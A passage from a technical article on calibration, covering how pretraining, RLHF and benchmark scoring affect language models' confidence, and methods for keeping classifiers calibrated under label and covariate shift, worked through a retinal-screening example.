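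The last measure is the percentage a model writes when someone asks how sure it is. Because that percentage is text, pretraining rewards the model for writing what people would write there, not for giving a percentage that matches how often it is right. A model can be calibrated on one of these measures and not on the others.

### Early results on multiple-choice questions

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues tested four Anthropic models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters. They labelled each possible answer with a letter and measured the probability the model gave each letter. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of questions, including those in TruthfulQA. Calibration generally improved with model size, and also improved when the prompt contained a few solved examples.

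Calibration depended on the question format, though. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration got worse. Even the largest model chose that option too rarely, and adding 20 solved examples to the prompt didn't help.

OpenAI measured GPT-4's expected calibration error (ECE) on part of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The ECE was 0.7% after pretraining and 7.4% after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

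Post-training can make a model more useful and still leave its probabilities worse. But GPT-4 was much better calibrated than GPT-3.5 on official practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that when GPT-4 gave its answers an average probability of 96%, 93% of them were right, compared with only 55% for GPT-3.5 at a similar confidence.

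### Why post-training changes the probabilities

Post-training often includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, a second network learns to predict which reply they prefer, and the language model then trains to get high scores from that network. Post-training changes both the data, which are now instructions and conversations, and the objective. The new objective can ruin calibration even without dataset shift.

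Suppose that for a certain kind of question, answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30% of the time. The model can't tell which case it is in. It answers A with probability v and gets a reward of 1 whenever it is right. Its expected reward is

0.7v + 0.3(1 − v) = 0.3 + 0.4v,

which is highest at v = 1. Cross-entropy on the same questions is lowest at v = 0.7. Training for reward therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%, although A is still right only 70% of the time, and this happens even if the test questions come from exactly the same distribution.

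Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model, which keeps the probabilities from going all the way to 100%. Kadavath and colleagues found that an RLHF model looked very miscalibrated, but that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three sets of questions. One would expect this if RLHF had mostly sharpened the probabilities. For example, raising the odds to the power of 2.5 turns 70% into 89%, and dividing the logits by 2.5 turns it back into 70%. Kadavath and colleagues warned that heavier reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that no temperature can correct.

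A comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) helps separate the effect of the data from that of the objective. The first version had only been pretrained. The second had also been trained on example replies to instructions, still with cross-entropy. After both of those stages, the third had gone through direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies and does not use a proper loss. Only the third was badly miscalibrated. This suggests that the new objective was the main cause, although the comparison covers a single family of models and the preference pairs were also new data.

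### When calibration on tokens gives calibration on meanings

Training a model to predict tokens doesn't obviously make it calibrated about the meaning of whole answers. Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation of how it could, based on Błasiok and colleagues' result that a network is calibrated if no simple adjustment of its outputs would lower its loss.

Suppose that on the questions where 70% of a model's sampled replies agree, the majority answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its cross-entropy by making every phrasing of the majority answer slightly less probable. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment lowers its loss. They assume that pretraining finds any such adjustment that is easy for the model to learn.

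How easily a language model can adjust the overall probability of an answer depends on the question. The model writes one token at a time, so to make answers that mean "Paris" less probable, it has to start by changing the probabilities of the first token. To do that, it must estimate, before writing anything, how likely its reply is to mean Paris. This is plausible for a question about a capital city, but much less plausible for a long mathematical problem, where the answer depends on working that the model hasn't done yet.

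The explanation predicts that pretrained models will be well calibrated when they answer directly. It gives no reason to expect good calibration after reinforcement learning, or when a model reasons step by step before answering. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 evaluations, using models with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters, two sets of mathematics questions and two sets of factual questions. They sampled 50 replies to each question.

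Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with fewer than a billion parameters. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, and most of those were overconfident.

Step-by-step reasoning made pretrained models underconfident on mathematics. On school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but it often won by a small margin. If 25 of 50 replies give the same answer and the rest are spread across other answers, the confidence is 50%, even if such answers are right 95% of the time.

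Nakkiran and colleagues also tested this explanation by training small add-ons for five models to predict the spread of a model's answers from the question alone. Models whose spread was easier to predict were also better calibrated. This supports the explanation, though not every step has been proved. In particular, it assumes that pretraining finds all the easy adjustments.

Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation also assumes that each set of questions resembles a reasonably large part of the pretraining text. If it resembles only a tiny part, mistakes on it barely affect the pretraining loss, just as mistakes on very young patients barely affected the loss of the network trained at a hospital. They expect the explanation to fail on TruthfulQA, where what people usually write differs from the truth. Kadavath and colleagues did find good calibration on TruthfulQA, but their questions listed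 the true answer next to the popular one, which makes it a different task.

### Must a calibrated model state falsehoods?

Calibration on text can itself lead a language model to "hallucinate", or produce plausible falsehoods, as Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala argued in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts.

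Suppose the training text contains 1,000 true sentences that each state someone's birthday, and 200 of them state a birthday that appears only once. If we hide one of the 1,000 at random, there is a 20% chance that the rest of the text doesn't contain that person's birthday. The hidden sentence is like a new sentence from the same distribution, so about 20% of new birthday sentences will state a birthday that the training text lacks. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

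A model that only repeated birthdays from its training text would not be calibrated as a generator of text, because it would give all of those new sentences a probability of zero, although they make up 20% of new birthday sentences. To be calibrated, it has to produce unfamiliar birthdays about 20% of the time. But its training text has no information about which of the 365 dates is right for a person the text doesn't mention, so nearly all of these sentences will be false.

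More generally, the theorem shows that the rate of falsehoods is at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, minus the model's miscalibration and some terms that are small when there is a lot of data and plausible falsehoods far outnumber truths. Kalai and Vempala point out that the theorem gives no reason to expect errors about facts that appear many times or facts that follow rules, such as sums.

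"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" overstates Kalai and Vempala's theorem, which uses "calibrated" to describe how a model generates text rather than how it forecasts answers to questions. Asked for a stranger's birthday, a model could give each date a probability of 1/365 and reply that it doesn't know, which would be perfectly calibrated and contain nothing false. The falsehoods come from picking one date and stating it as fact, as sentences in the training text do. The conflict is therefore between being truthful and imitating confident text. Kalai and Vempala suggest that post-training may be needed to reduce such falsehoods, and a post-trained model no longer has to imitate its training text.

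The bound also assumes that the model writes about the same mix of facts as its training text. If users ask about obscure people much more often than the text mentions them, the model could lack the answer far more than 20% of the time.

### How test scores reward guessing

Kalai and Vempala returned to the subject with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), where they also try to explain why falsehoods survive post-training. They blame how benchmarks are scored. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a 20% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" earns none. Developers who choose models by their scores will therefore tend to choose models that guess.

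Their remedy is to announce a confidence threshold t with each question and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If p is the probability of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is above t. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points, and the guess with a 20% chance now has an expected score of 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2.

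However, a model can guess and still be calibrated if it accurately reports that it is only 20% sure. The usual scoring neither rewards nor punishes it for reporting this. The argument is therefore a better explanation of false answers stated without qualification than of why post-training distorted GPT-4's probabilities on MMLU.

The proposed scoring is also less demanding than a proper loss for probabilities. At a threshold of 75%, a model that gives its answer a probability of 76% gets the same score as one that gives the same answer 99%, while the Brier score would distinguish them. A model can only abstain at the right times if its confidence is accurate on the questions it is asked. A good scoring method on benchmark questions can encourage accurate confidence on similar questions, but it doesn't guarantee it on different ones.

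### What happens when the questions change

Researchers can check this by training a model's confidence on one set of questions and testing that confidence on another. Kadavath and colleagues added an output to their models to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly. For each training question, they sampled 30 answers and used the share that were correct as the target for this output.

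When they trained this output only on trivia questions, it was very well calibrated on new trivia questions but often poorly calibrated, and mostly underconfident, on other tasks. The table compares the largest model's results after training on trivia alone and after training on the first four tasks listed. AUC measures only how well the output ranks the questions.

| Task | AUC, trivia only | Brier score, trivia only | AUC, four tasks | Brier score, four tasks |
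|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Completing stories | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

On arithmetic, the output trained on trivia ranked questions well by difficulty, but its probabilities didn't match how often the model was right. Its Brier score was more than four times as high as after training on all four tasks. On story completion it gave every question a low probability, and its Brier score was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. Neither training set included the school mathematics problems. Training on all four tasks gave better calibration on them than training on trivia alone, but it made the output overconfident instead of underconfident.

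An earlier study, *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020), had more favourable results. The study tested BERT and RoBERTa, two early pretrained models, on tasks such as recognising paraphrases. On harder data from other domains, the comparison models' calibration error was up to 3.5 times as high as theirs. Pretraining on varied text can therefore reduce the loss of calibration when the data changes, even if it doesn't prevent it.

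In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (October 2026), Xie, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B on the 2,251 training questions of ARC-Easy, a set of easier school science exam questions. They then tested it on harder exam questions (ARC-Challenge), other science questions (SciQ) and questions about everyday situations (CommonsenseQA). The model's ECE was 6.5% on new ARC-Easy questions but 25.4% on CommonsenseQA.

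The shift probably doesn't account for the whole increase, because the results were almost as bad when Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on the training questions of ARC-Challenge and SciQ. The table also includes their own method, which keeps the model's predictions closer to those of an early, less confident version.

| Test questions | Ordinary, trained on same set | Ordinary, trained on ARC-Easy | Xie and colleagues' method, trained on same set | Xie and colleagues' method, trained on ARC-Easy |
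|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 6.5% | 6.5% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| SciQ | 6.4% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| ARC-Challenge | 17.2% | 18.3% | 3.6% | 9.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | not reported | 25.4% | not reported | 12.5% |

With ordinary fine-tuning, changing the training set added only about one point to the ECE on ARC-Challenge. Most of the calibration error arose because the model was almost certain of nearly every answer. On all four sets, the ECE of the model trained on ARC-Easy was about nine-tenths of its error rate. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was at least 97% on every set, so the gap between its confidence and its accuracy was larger on harder questions.

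This overconfidence grew during fine-tuning. On SciQ, continued fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 93.0% to 93.4%, while the ECE rose from 2.8% to 6.3%. Fine-tuning used cross-entropy, a proper loss, which again did not prevent overconfidence on a small dataset.

A shift in the data can hardly worsen the calibration of a model that is already close to 100% certain of everything. Xie and colleagues' method removed most of the overconfidence on the source data, which made the effect of the shift much easier to see. The ECE on ARC-Challenge was 3.6% after training on its own questions and 9.3% after training on ARC-Easy.

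#### Less evidence for the same question

A shift can also remove information that the answer depends on. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. The model saw up to 18 frames from each video and stated its confidence in each answer. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 1.8%. When Ortiz repeated the questions with only six frames, the median stated confidence was still 0.9. Confidence based on token probabilities also fell too little.

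Ortiz's figures partly contradict his conclusion that the model's confidence doesn't track how much evidence it has. At the same confidence threshold, the model answered 64% of the questions when it had all the frames and 54% when it had six, with an error rate of about 9% in both cases. The threshold still kept errors down with six frames because the model's confidence fell on some of the questions, though the median doesn't show this.

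Llama3-8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash are much weaker than the strongest models of 2026. The stronger models are more accurate, which limits how overconfident they can be on easy questions, but their post-training was also different. The results for Llama3-8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash therefore cannot be used to estimate the stronger models' calibration error on hard questions.

### From benchmark questions to users' questions

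A benchmark is a sample from its own distribution of questions, and how people choose those questions can affect calibration. SimpleQA, one of the benchmarks Nakkiran and colleagues used, consists of factual questions selected to be hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 80% to each of its answers to 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. The makers of a benchmark keep only the questions that an earlier model got wrong, which include all 200 that this model gets wrong and 150 that it gets right. The model is right on 43% of these 350 questions but still assigns 80% to each answer, so the selection alone makes a calibrated model overconfident by 37 points. Such a benchmark would exaggerate the overconfidence that ordinary users encounter.

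Selection doesn't always do this much harm, since pretrained models that answered directly were also well calibrated on SimpleQA. But Nakkiran and colleagues put five solved examples in every prompt, and Kadavath and colleagues often took such examples from the test set. These examples, which users rarely provide, give the model information about the target distribution.

Calibration can also fail because the right answers change after training. Most of GPT-4's pretraining data cuts off in September 2021. A question about who leads a country may have the same wording in 2021 and 2023 but a different right answer. This is called concept shift, and it can't be detected from the question alone. A model could be calibrated on a 2021 benchmark but confidently wrong about the same questions two years later.

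Users also ask for long replies, but most benchmarks have one short correct answer per question. If a reply contains 20 claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that they are all true is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* describes measuring the calibration of long answers as an open area of research.

To measure how well calibrated a model is for its users, a company would have to sample their questions and pay experts to check the model's answers. The result would still be only an average over all users' questions. Because of grouping loss, a model that is calibrated on average can be overconfident for someone who asks only about law.

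## Can calibration be restored without labels from the new data?

A screening programme that installs the retina software has thousands of new scans within weeks, but it may not know for years which of the people had the disease. Meanwhile, its staff can use the hospital's labelled scans and their own unlabelled ones. The unlabelled scans show how the mix of inputs has changed, but without labels the staff can't measure how often people given a particular probability have the disease. Any correction therefore has to assume something about how the hospital's data and the programme's data are related.

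### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose the programme has a million unlabelled scans. In world A, 10% of the people scanned have the disease, and in world B, 50% do. The programme's scans and the hospital's labelled scans are the same in both worlds. Only the relationship between scan and disease in the programme differs.

Any method receives the same data in both worlds, so it produces the same outputs. Call their average m. The ECE is never smaller than the gap between the average output and the base rate, because averaging over all the cases can only let overestimates and underestimates cancel. The ECE is therefore at least |m − 0.1| in world A and at least |m − 0.5| in world B. These two bounds add up to at least 0.4, so the ECE is at least 0.2 in one of the worlds. If nobody is ill in one world and everybody is ill in the other, the same argument gives a lower bound of 0.5.

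Neither more unlabeled scans nor a better network would help. Even a forecaster who only wants to repeat the base rate can't, because he doesn't know it. A Bayesian who thought the two worlds equally likely could answer 30% for everyone, which is calibrated on average over both worlds but off by 20 percentage points in each.

Similar results exist for accuracy. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) study which assumptions would let a learner succeed with labelled training data and unlabelled test data. They consider three: that the training and test inputs have similar distributions, that some classifier available to the learner has low error on both, and that the shift is a covariate shift. They prove that if either of the first two is dropped, the remaining two assumptions can't guarantee success, so covariate shift alone isn't enough.

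### Estimating the new base rates

The label-shift formula requires the new base rates, which a clinic without labels doesn't know. Saerens and colleagues estimate them from the network's own outputs. Their procedure starts from the base rates in the training data and alternates between two steps:

1. Correct every output with the label-shift formula, using the current estimate of the base rates.
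2. Average the corrected outputs for each class, and take these averages as the new estimate.

The procedure stops when its estimate of the base rates no longer changes. It relies on the fact that correct probabilities must average to the base rate. It is a case of the EM (expectation–maximisation) algorithm, so no round makes the new inputs less probable under the estimated base rates.

In the clinic from earlier, a network trained at 50% prevalence gives 140 of 1,000 people an output of 0.9 and the other 860 an output of 0.1. The clinic doesn't know that the true prevalence is 5%.

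| Round | Estimated prevalence | Corrected 0.9 | Corrected 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 0.90 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 21.2% | 0.71 | 0.029 |
| 2 | 12.4% | 0.56 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 9.2% | 0.48 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 5.3% | 0.34 | 0.006 |
| Limit | 5.0% | 0.32 | 0.006 |

An older method finds the share of ill patients in one step. In the training data, the network outputs 0.9 for 90% of ill people and 10% of healthy people. At the clinic, it outputs 0.9 for 14% of patients. If q is the share of the clinic's patients who are ill, then 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.14, so q is 5%. The two methods agree here because there are only two possible outputs. When the outputs vary continuously, the older method uses only the network's yes-or-no decisions, while the EM procedure uses the probabilities.

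In the artificial test described earlier, Saerens and colleagues' procedure settled within five rounds. When the true share of a class was 10%, it estimated 14.7% on average, compared with 18.1% for the older method. Correcting the outputs with this estimate gave an accuracy of 93.6%, close to the 94.0% with the true base rates. They also trained networks on three small medical datasets, with 50 cases of each class, and tested them where one class made up only 20%:

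| Dataset | Estimated share | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accuracy with true base rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.8% | 67.4% | 76.3% | 78.3% |
| Breast cancer | 18.0% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 92.6% |
| Liver disorders | 24.6% | 68.0% | 75.7% | 79.1% |

#### When the procedure fails

Accuracy is a weak test of probabilities, since an output of 51% for the correct class counts as much as one of 99%. Esuli, Molinari and Sebastiani (2020), in *A Critical Reassessment of the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker Algorithm for Posterior Probability Adjustment*, measured the quality of the probabilities directly in large text-classification experiments. The algorithm improved them only when there were very few classes and the classifier was already calibrated. With more classes or an uncalibrated classifier, it often didn't converge and made the probabilities worse.

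The procedure can produce large errors if the network is not already calibrated on the source data. Suppose the clinic's network is overconfident and outputs 0.99 and 0.01 where it should have output 0.9 and 0.1. The procedure then converges to a prevalence of 13% and corrects the 0.99 to 0.94, although only 32% of the people with that output are ill. The stopping rule does not detect the error, because the corrected outputs do average 13%. Esuli and colleagues point out that this agreement between the outputs and the estimated base rates is necessary for calibration but not sufficient. A clinic should therefore calibrate the network on labelled source data before using the procedure.

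The assumption of label shift may also be false. Suppose screening catches the disease so early that only 60% of ill people get the higher output, instead of 90%. Of 1,000 people, 30 ill ones and 95 healthy ones now get 0.9, so the procedure estimates a prevalence of 3.1% instead of the true 5%. The other 875 people get 0.1, which the procedure corrects to about 0.4%. But 20 of them are ill, or 2.3%, which is about six times the corrected probability.

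How people choose the training examples can also break the assumption. In active learning, annotators save effort by labelling the examples that a classifier ranks as most useful. In *Active learning and the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker algorithm*, Molinari, Esuli and Sebastiani (2022) found that the algorithm failed to improve the probabilities on a collection of news texts when the training examples were chosen this way. They attribute the failure to how the chosen examples are distributed, not to the size of the change in base rates. The classifier's ranking depends on the inputs, so the labelled inputs within each class no longer look like those in the unlabelled data.

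#### What a guarantee for label shift looks like

Podkopaev and Ramdas give a bound on the error that remains after correcting the class frequencies in each bin. If w is the true weight of each class (its new base rate divided by its old one) and ŵ is the estimate, then in every bin

target error ≤ 2κ × source error + 2 × (largest error in ŵ) / (smallest nonzero w),

where each "error" adds up the mistakes over all classes and κ is the largest weight divided by the smallest nonzero one. The estimated weights come from unlabelled target data, and good estimators approach the true weights as the data grow. The corrected frequencies then become calibrated on the target, whatever the network and whatever the shape of the classes.

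At the clinic, the weight is 0.05/0.50 = 0.1 for ill people and 0.95/0.50 = 1.9 for healthy ones, so κ is 19. Suppose the source frequency in the top bin is 0.91 instead of the true 0.90, an error of 0.02 over the two classes. Even with perfect weights, the bound allows an error of 0.76. The actual error is much smaller, since the corrected probability is 0.347 instead of 0.321, but an error of one percentage point at the hospital still grows to 2.6 points at the clinic.

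Podkopaev and Ramdas also describe a method that doesn't require estimating base rates, if a user will accept a set of possible classes instead of a probability. They choose a separate threshold for each class, so that the set contains "ill" for at least 90% of ill people and "healthy" for at least 90% of healthy people. Label shift doesn't change either percentage, so the set contains the truth at least 90% of the time at any prevalence. The sets are larger, though, and a doctor learns little from a set that contains both "ill" and "healthy".

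### Reweighting the labelled data

Under covariate shift, only the mix of inputs changes. Importance weighting approximates the new mix by giving some labelled source examples more weight than others.

In the earlier example, the software outputs 0.7 for scans with bleeding, where the true rate is 0.9, and for scans with faint spots, where it is 0.5. The weights at the new clinic are 0.2 and 1.8. Suppose the hospital has 500 labelled scans of each kind, with 450 ill patients in the bleeding group and 250 in the other. The weighted share of ill patients is

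(0.2 × 450 + 1.8 × 250) / (0.2 × 500 + 1.8 × 500) = 540/1,000 = 0.54.

The corrected value of 0.54 is exactly the rate among the clinic's patients with an output of 0.7, and calculating it required no labels from the clinic. Replacing 0.7 with this value restores calibration there, although the software still can't tell the two kinds of scan apart.

The same weights can be applied to a loss. The weighted average loss on the source equals the average loss on the target, so one can fit a temperature for the target using only source labels. In an artificial example with points in a plane, Pampari and Ermon found that weighted recalibration gave nearly the same probabilities as recalibration with target labels, but they knew the exact weights because they had generated the data themselves.

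For real data someone has to estimate the weights. One way is to train a second classifier, called a discriminator, to tell source inputs from target inputs. If it sees equal numbers of both and gives an input the probability g of coming from the source, then

w = (1 − g)/g.

With 1,000 scans from each place, 500 of the hospital scans and 100 of the clinic scans show bleeding, so g is 5/6 and w is correctly 0.2. For faint spots, g is 500/1,400 and w is 1.8. The formula works only if g is a correct probability, so correcting the first network's calibration depends on the calibration of the network that estimates g.

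#### How well weighting works on images

Park and colleagues tested this on networks that classify digits and networks that classify office objects. USPS and MNIST are collections of handwritten digits, and SVHN consists of photographed house numbers. The pictures of office objects come from Amazon or from a digital camera. The full method combines weights with matched features, which it produces by training an extra part of the network so that the discriminator can hardly distinguish source from target. The table gives the ECE on the target, averaged over ten runs.

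| Source and target | No correction | Temperature from source | Weighted temperature | Weights and matched features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to MNIST (no shift) | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| USPS to MNIST | 42.4% | 36.9% | 7.7% | 10.6% |
| MNIST to USPS | 21.3% | 12.2% | 15.9% | 10.9% |
| SVHN to MNIST | 33.9% | 28.6% | 26.1% | 21.6% |
| MNIST to SVHN | 60.0% | 10.3% | 25.5% | 8.6% |
| Camera to Amazon | 35.1% | 66.2% | 65.9% | 21.3% |

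Weighting alone worked very well from USPS to MNIST. It did worse than ordinary temperature scaling from MNIST to USPS and from MNIST to SVHN, and very slightly worse when there was no shift. From camera to Amazon pictures, it made almost no difference. The network was right on only 30% of the Amazon images, yet its average confidence after temperature scaling was about 96%. Weighting probably made little difference because the network got nearly all the camera images right. If so, it still gets nearly all of them right after reweighting, and no choice of weights will reveal its mistakes on the Amazon images.

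The full method had the lowest ECE in most of these cases, though its ECE was often still above 10%. Its results also varied a lot between runs. From MNIST to SVHN, its ECE averaged 8.6%, with a standard deviation of 5.6 points. Park and colleagues attribute this variation to chance differences in the discriminator.

Matching the features can also fail in a way that unlabelled data can't reveal. If the network maps the target's sevens onto the source's ones and its ones onto the source's sevens, the two sets of features may match perfectly. The network would then assign its confidence to the wrong digits.

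#### Large weights and unfamiliar inputs

Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, prove a guarantee for weighted frequencies like the 0.54. Suppose the weights are known and lie between L and U, and the source data fill B bins about equally. With n labelled cases and a fixed constant c, the error in every bin is at most

c × (U/L)² × √(B ln(6B/α) / 2n)

with probability at least 1 − α, provided n is large enough. The guarantee needs no assumption about the network or the shape of the data. If the weights have to be estimated, the method still becomes calibrated in the limit as long as the estimates approach the true weights everywhere. Gupta and colleagues add that if the weights are unknown and behave badly enough, the problem is hopeless.

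For the scans, U/L is 1.8/0.2 = 9, so the worst-case bound is 81 times as large as without a shift. By a common rule of thumb, a weighted sample is equivalent to (Σw)²/Σw² equally weighted cases, which is about 610 for the 1,000 scans. A shift to the children's hospital reduces the effective sample size far more. Very young patients are 1% of the original hospital's cases and have a weight of 100, while everyone else has a weight of 0, so only 100 out of 10,000 labelled scans still count.

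Large weights are also hard to estimate. An input's weight is 49 if the discriminator gives it a 2% chance of coming from the source, and 99 if the chance is 1%, so an error of one percentage point roughly doubles that case's influence. If each scanner's noise identifies its images, a good discriminator may give every image a probability close to 0 or 1. The weights are then close to zero for all the labelled cases, even if the noise has nothing to do with disease.

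Weighting can't work if the target contains inputs that the source never produces. Suppose some people in the screening programme have a kind of lesion that no hospital patient had. Covariate shift implies that the rate of disease among people with such a lesion would be the same in both places, but the hospital's data don't contain that rate. A high rate and a low rate would both be consistent with covariate shift and all the available data, yet they would require different outputs.

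Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the difficulty can persist under much stronger assumptions. Even if some classifier in a small, known collection makes no errors on the target, the amount of data required can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, though, most of these data can be unlabelled target cases, so unlabelled data provably help when the assumptions hold.

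### Calibration in many groups at once

Importance weighting must be redone for every new clinic. Multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, prepares a model for many clinics in advance by calibrating it within each of a chosen set of groups, such as patients over 60 or patients with bleeding.

Write c(x) = 1 if case x belongs to a group and 0 if it doesn't. A model is multicalibrated if, for every group c in the collection and every output v,

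E_S[c(X) × (Y − f(X)) | f(X) = v] ≈ 0.

Suppose that the importance weights of some target are a sum of groups multiplied by fixed numbers, w(x) = a₁c₁(x) + a₂c₂(x) + …. The weighted error at output v is then the sum of the groups' errors multiplied by the same numbers. Each group's error is close to zero, so the model is nearly calibrated on the target. For the two kinds of scan, w is 0.2 times the bleeding group plus 1.8 times the spots group. The same model would work at a clinic with any other pair of weights, without anyone having to estimate them.

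To train such a model, a program repeatedly finds a group and an output level where the average error is too large, and shifts the outputs of those cases by that error. If these cases make up a share s of the data and their average error is δ, the shift lowers the expected squared error by s × δ². With s at least 1% and δ at least 0.05, every correction removes at least 0.000025, so a model that starts with a squared error of 0.2 needs at most 8,000 corrections. But each group needs enough labelled cases to distinguish a real error from chance variation, so including small groups requires a larger dataset.

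Michael Kim and colleagues applied this idea to estimates of averages, such as the share of people in a new population who are ill, in a 2022 paper on "universal adaptability". Estimates from a model trained once on the source data could be about as accurate as estimates reweighted separately for each target population, as long as the collection of groups was rich enough to describe the weights.

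The protection ends where the groups do. Suppose the software outputs 0.7 for four kinds of patient, in equal numbers, with these true rates of disease:

| | Bleeding | Faint spots |
|---|---|---|
| Over 60 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 60 or younger | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The rate is 0.7 among older patients, younger patients, patients with bleeding and patients with spots, so the software is perfectly calibrated in each group. But in a clinic that sees only older patients with bleeding and younger patients with spots, the rate is 0.9 and the software is underconfident by 20 points. Adding the combinations of age and scan result to the collection of groups would fix this, but the number of combinations doubles with every yes-or-no feature.

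### Calibration at several hospitals

Multicalibration deals with changes in the mix of inputs. Data from several hospitals can also help with some changes in how the inputs relate to the disease. Suppose portable scanners leave a mark on the image. One hospital uses them for its sickest patients, and 80% of patients with marked scans have the disease. Another uses them for routine visits, and only 40% do. A network that treats the mark as a sign of disease can't be calibrated for marked scans at both hospitals.

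If a model has to be calibrated at each hospital separately, it can't give marked scans the same probability at both when disease is more common among them at one. It has to rely on features whose link to disease is the same at both. In 2021, Yoav Wald and colleagues proved that, in simplified models, calibration on enough different training domains removes dependence on features like the mark, whose link to the outcome varies between domains. Such a model can stay calibrated at a new hospital where the mark has a different link to disease.

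If the disease rate among cases with an output of 70% is 70% at every training hospital, it is also 70% in any mixture of those hospitals' patients. This holds without assuming any model of the data. Calibration isn't guaranteed at a new hospital whose patients aren't such a mixture, unless we make further assumptions. If all the training hospitals used portable scanners in the same way, their data would give no reason to ignore the mark, however many hospitals there were.

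### The same data, different corrections

Unlabelled data often fit more than one assumption. In the earlier example, the 140 outputs of 0.9 and 860 outputs of 0.1 are perfectly consistent with either label shift or covariate shift. Under label shift, 50 of the 1,000 people are ill, including 32% of those with an output of 0.9. Under covariate shift, if the network's probabilities are exact, 90% of those with an output of 0.9 are ill, and the total number of ill people is 140 × 0.9 + 860 × 0.1 = 212, about four times as many.

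Tasche used an invented loan portfolio with 17 credit grades to see how far corrections for the same base rate can differ. The default rate was 1% in the source and expected to be 5% in the target, and he adjusted the default probabilities with eight methods. For three of these methods, the table shows the average adjusted probability, the AUC that the probabilities imply, and the average of their square roots. The square root is a simple stand-in for the similarly curved formulas that determine how much capital banks must hold.

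| Method | Average probability | AUC | Average square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected, on the source | 1.0% | 0.80 | 0.084 |
| Multiply all probabilities by one number, up to 100% | 5.0% | 0.95 | 0.132 |
| Label-shift formula | 6.0% | 0.93 | 0.160 |
| Choose two numbers to match the base rate and keep the AUC | 5.0% | 0.80 | 0.192 |

The last figure in the bottom row is 45% higher than the one for simple multiplication, although both methods match the expected default rate. Tasche prefers methods that keep the AUC, because he finds it more plausible that a model's ability to rank borrowers carries over, and because the results are more cautious. This preference is a judgement about banking that nothing in the new borrowers' data confirms.

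The label-shift formula missed its target of 5% because its assumption could not have held here. Under label shift, the new inputs must be a mixture of the two classes' old inputs, and the new credit grades were not such a mixture.

### What tests can detect

This kind of check can rule out label shift at the clinic too. An output of 0.9 goes to 90% of ill people and 10% of healthy people, so under label shift, between 10% and 90% of all patients should get it. If only 4% of a very large group got it, something other than the base rates must have changed. A share of 14% is consistent with label shift, but also with many other kinds of shift.

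Saerens and colleagues propose a test for whether the base rates have changed. It divides the probability of the new inputs under the newly estimated base rates by their probability under the old ones. If the base rates have not changed, twice the logarithm of this ratio approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom, where K is the number of classes. In their experiment on artificial data, with 1,000 new cases per run, the test clearly detected the change in all ten runs at every changed base rate and gave no false alarms when the base rate was the same. They recommend correcting the outputs only when the test detects a change, because an unnecessary correction slightly lowered accuracy.

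At the clinic, the test statistic is about 576, well above the 6.6 needed for significance at the 1% level. About a dozen patients would usually be enough to reach that level. But the test assumes label shift. A covariate shift that produced the same outputs would give the same statistic, and correcting for label shift would then turn good probabilities into bad ones.

A more general test is to train a discriminator to tell source inputs from target inputs. If it does better than chance on held-out inputs, the two sets differ. The test can detect any difference that the discriminator can learn, including harmless ones such as a new scanner's noise, so a positive result doesn't show that calibration has suffered. A test on the network's outputs isn't affected by noise that leaves the outputs unchanged, but it also misses changes among cases with the same output. If the clinic had as many outputs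 of 0.7 as the hospital, such a test would not detect that faint spots had replaced most of the bleeding.

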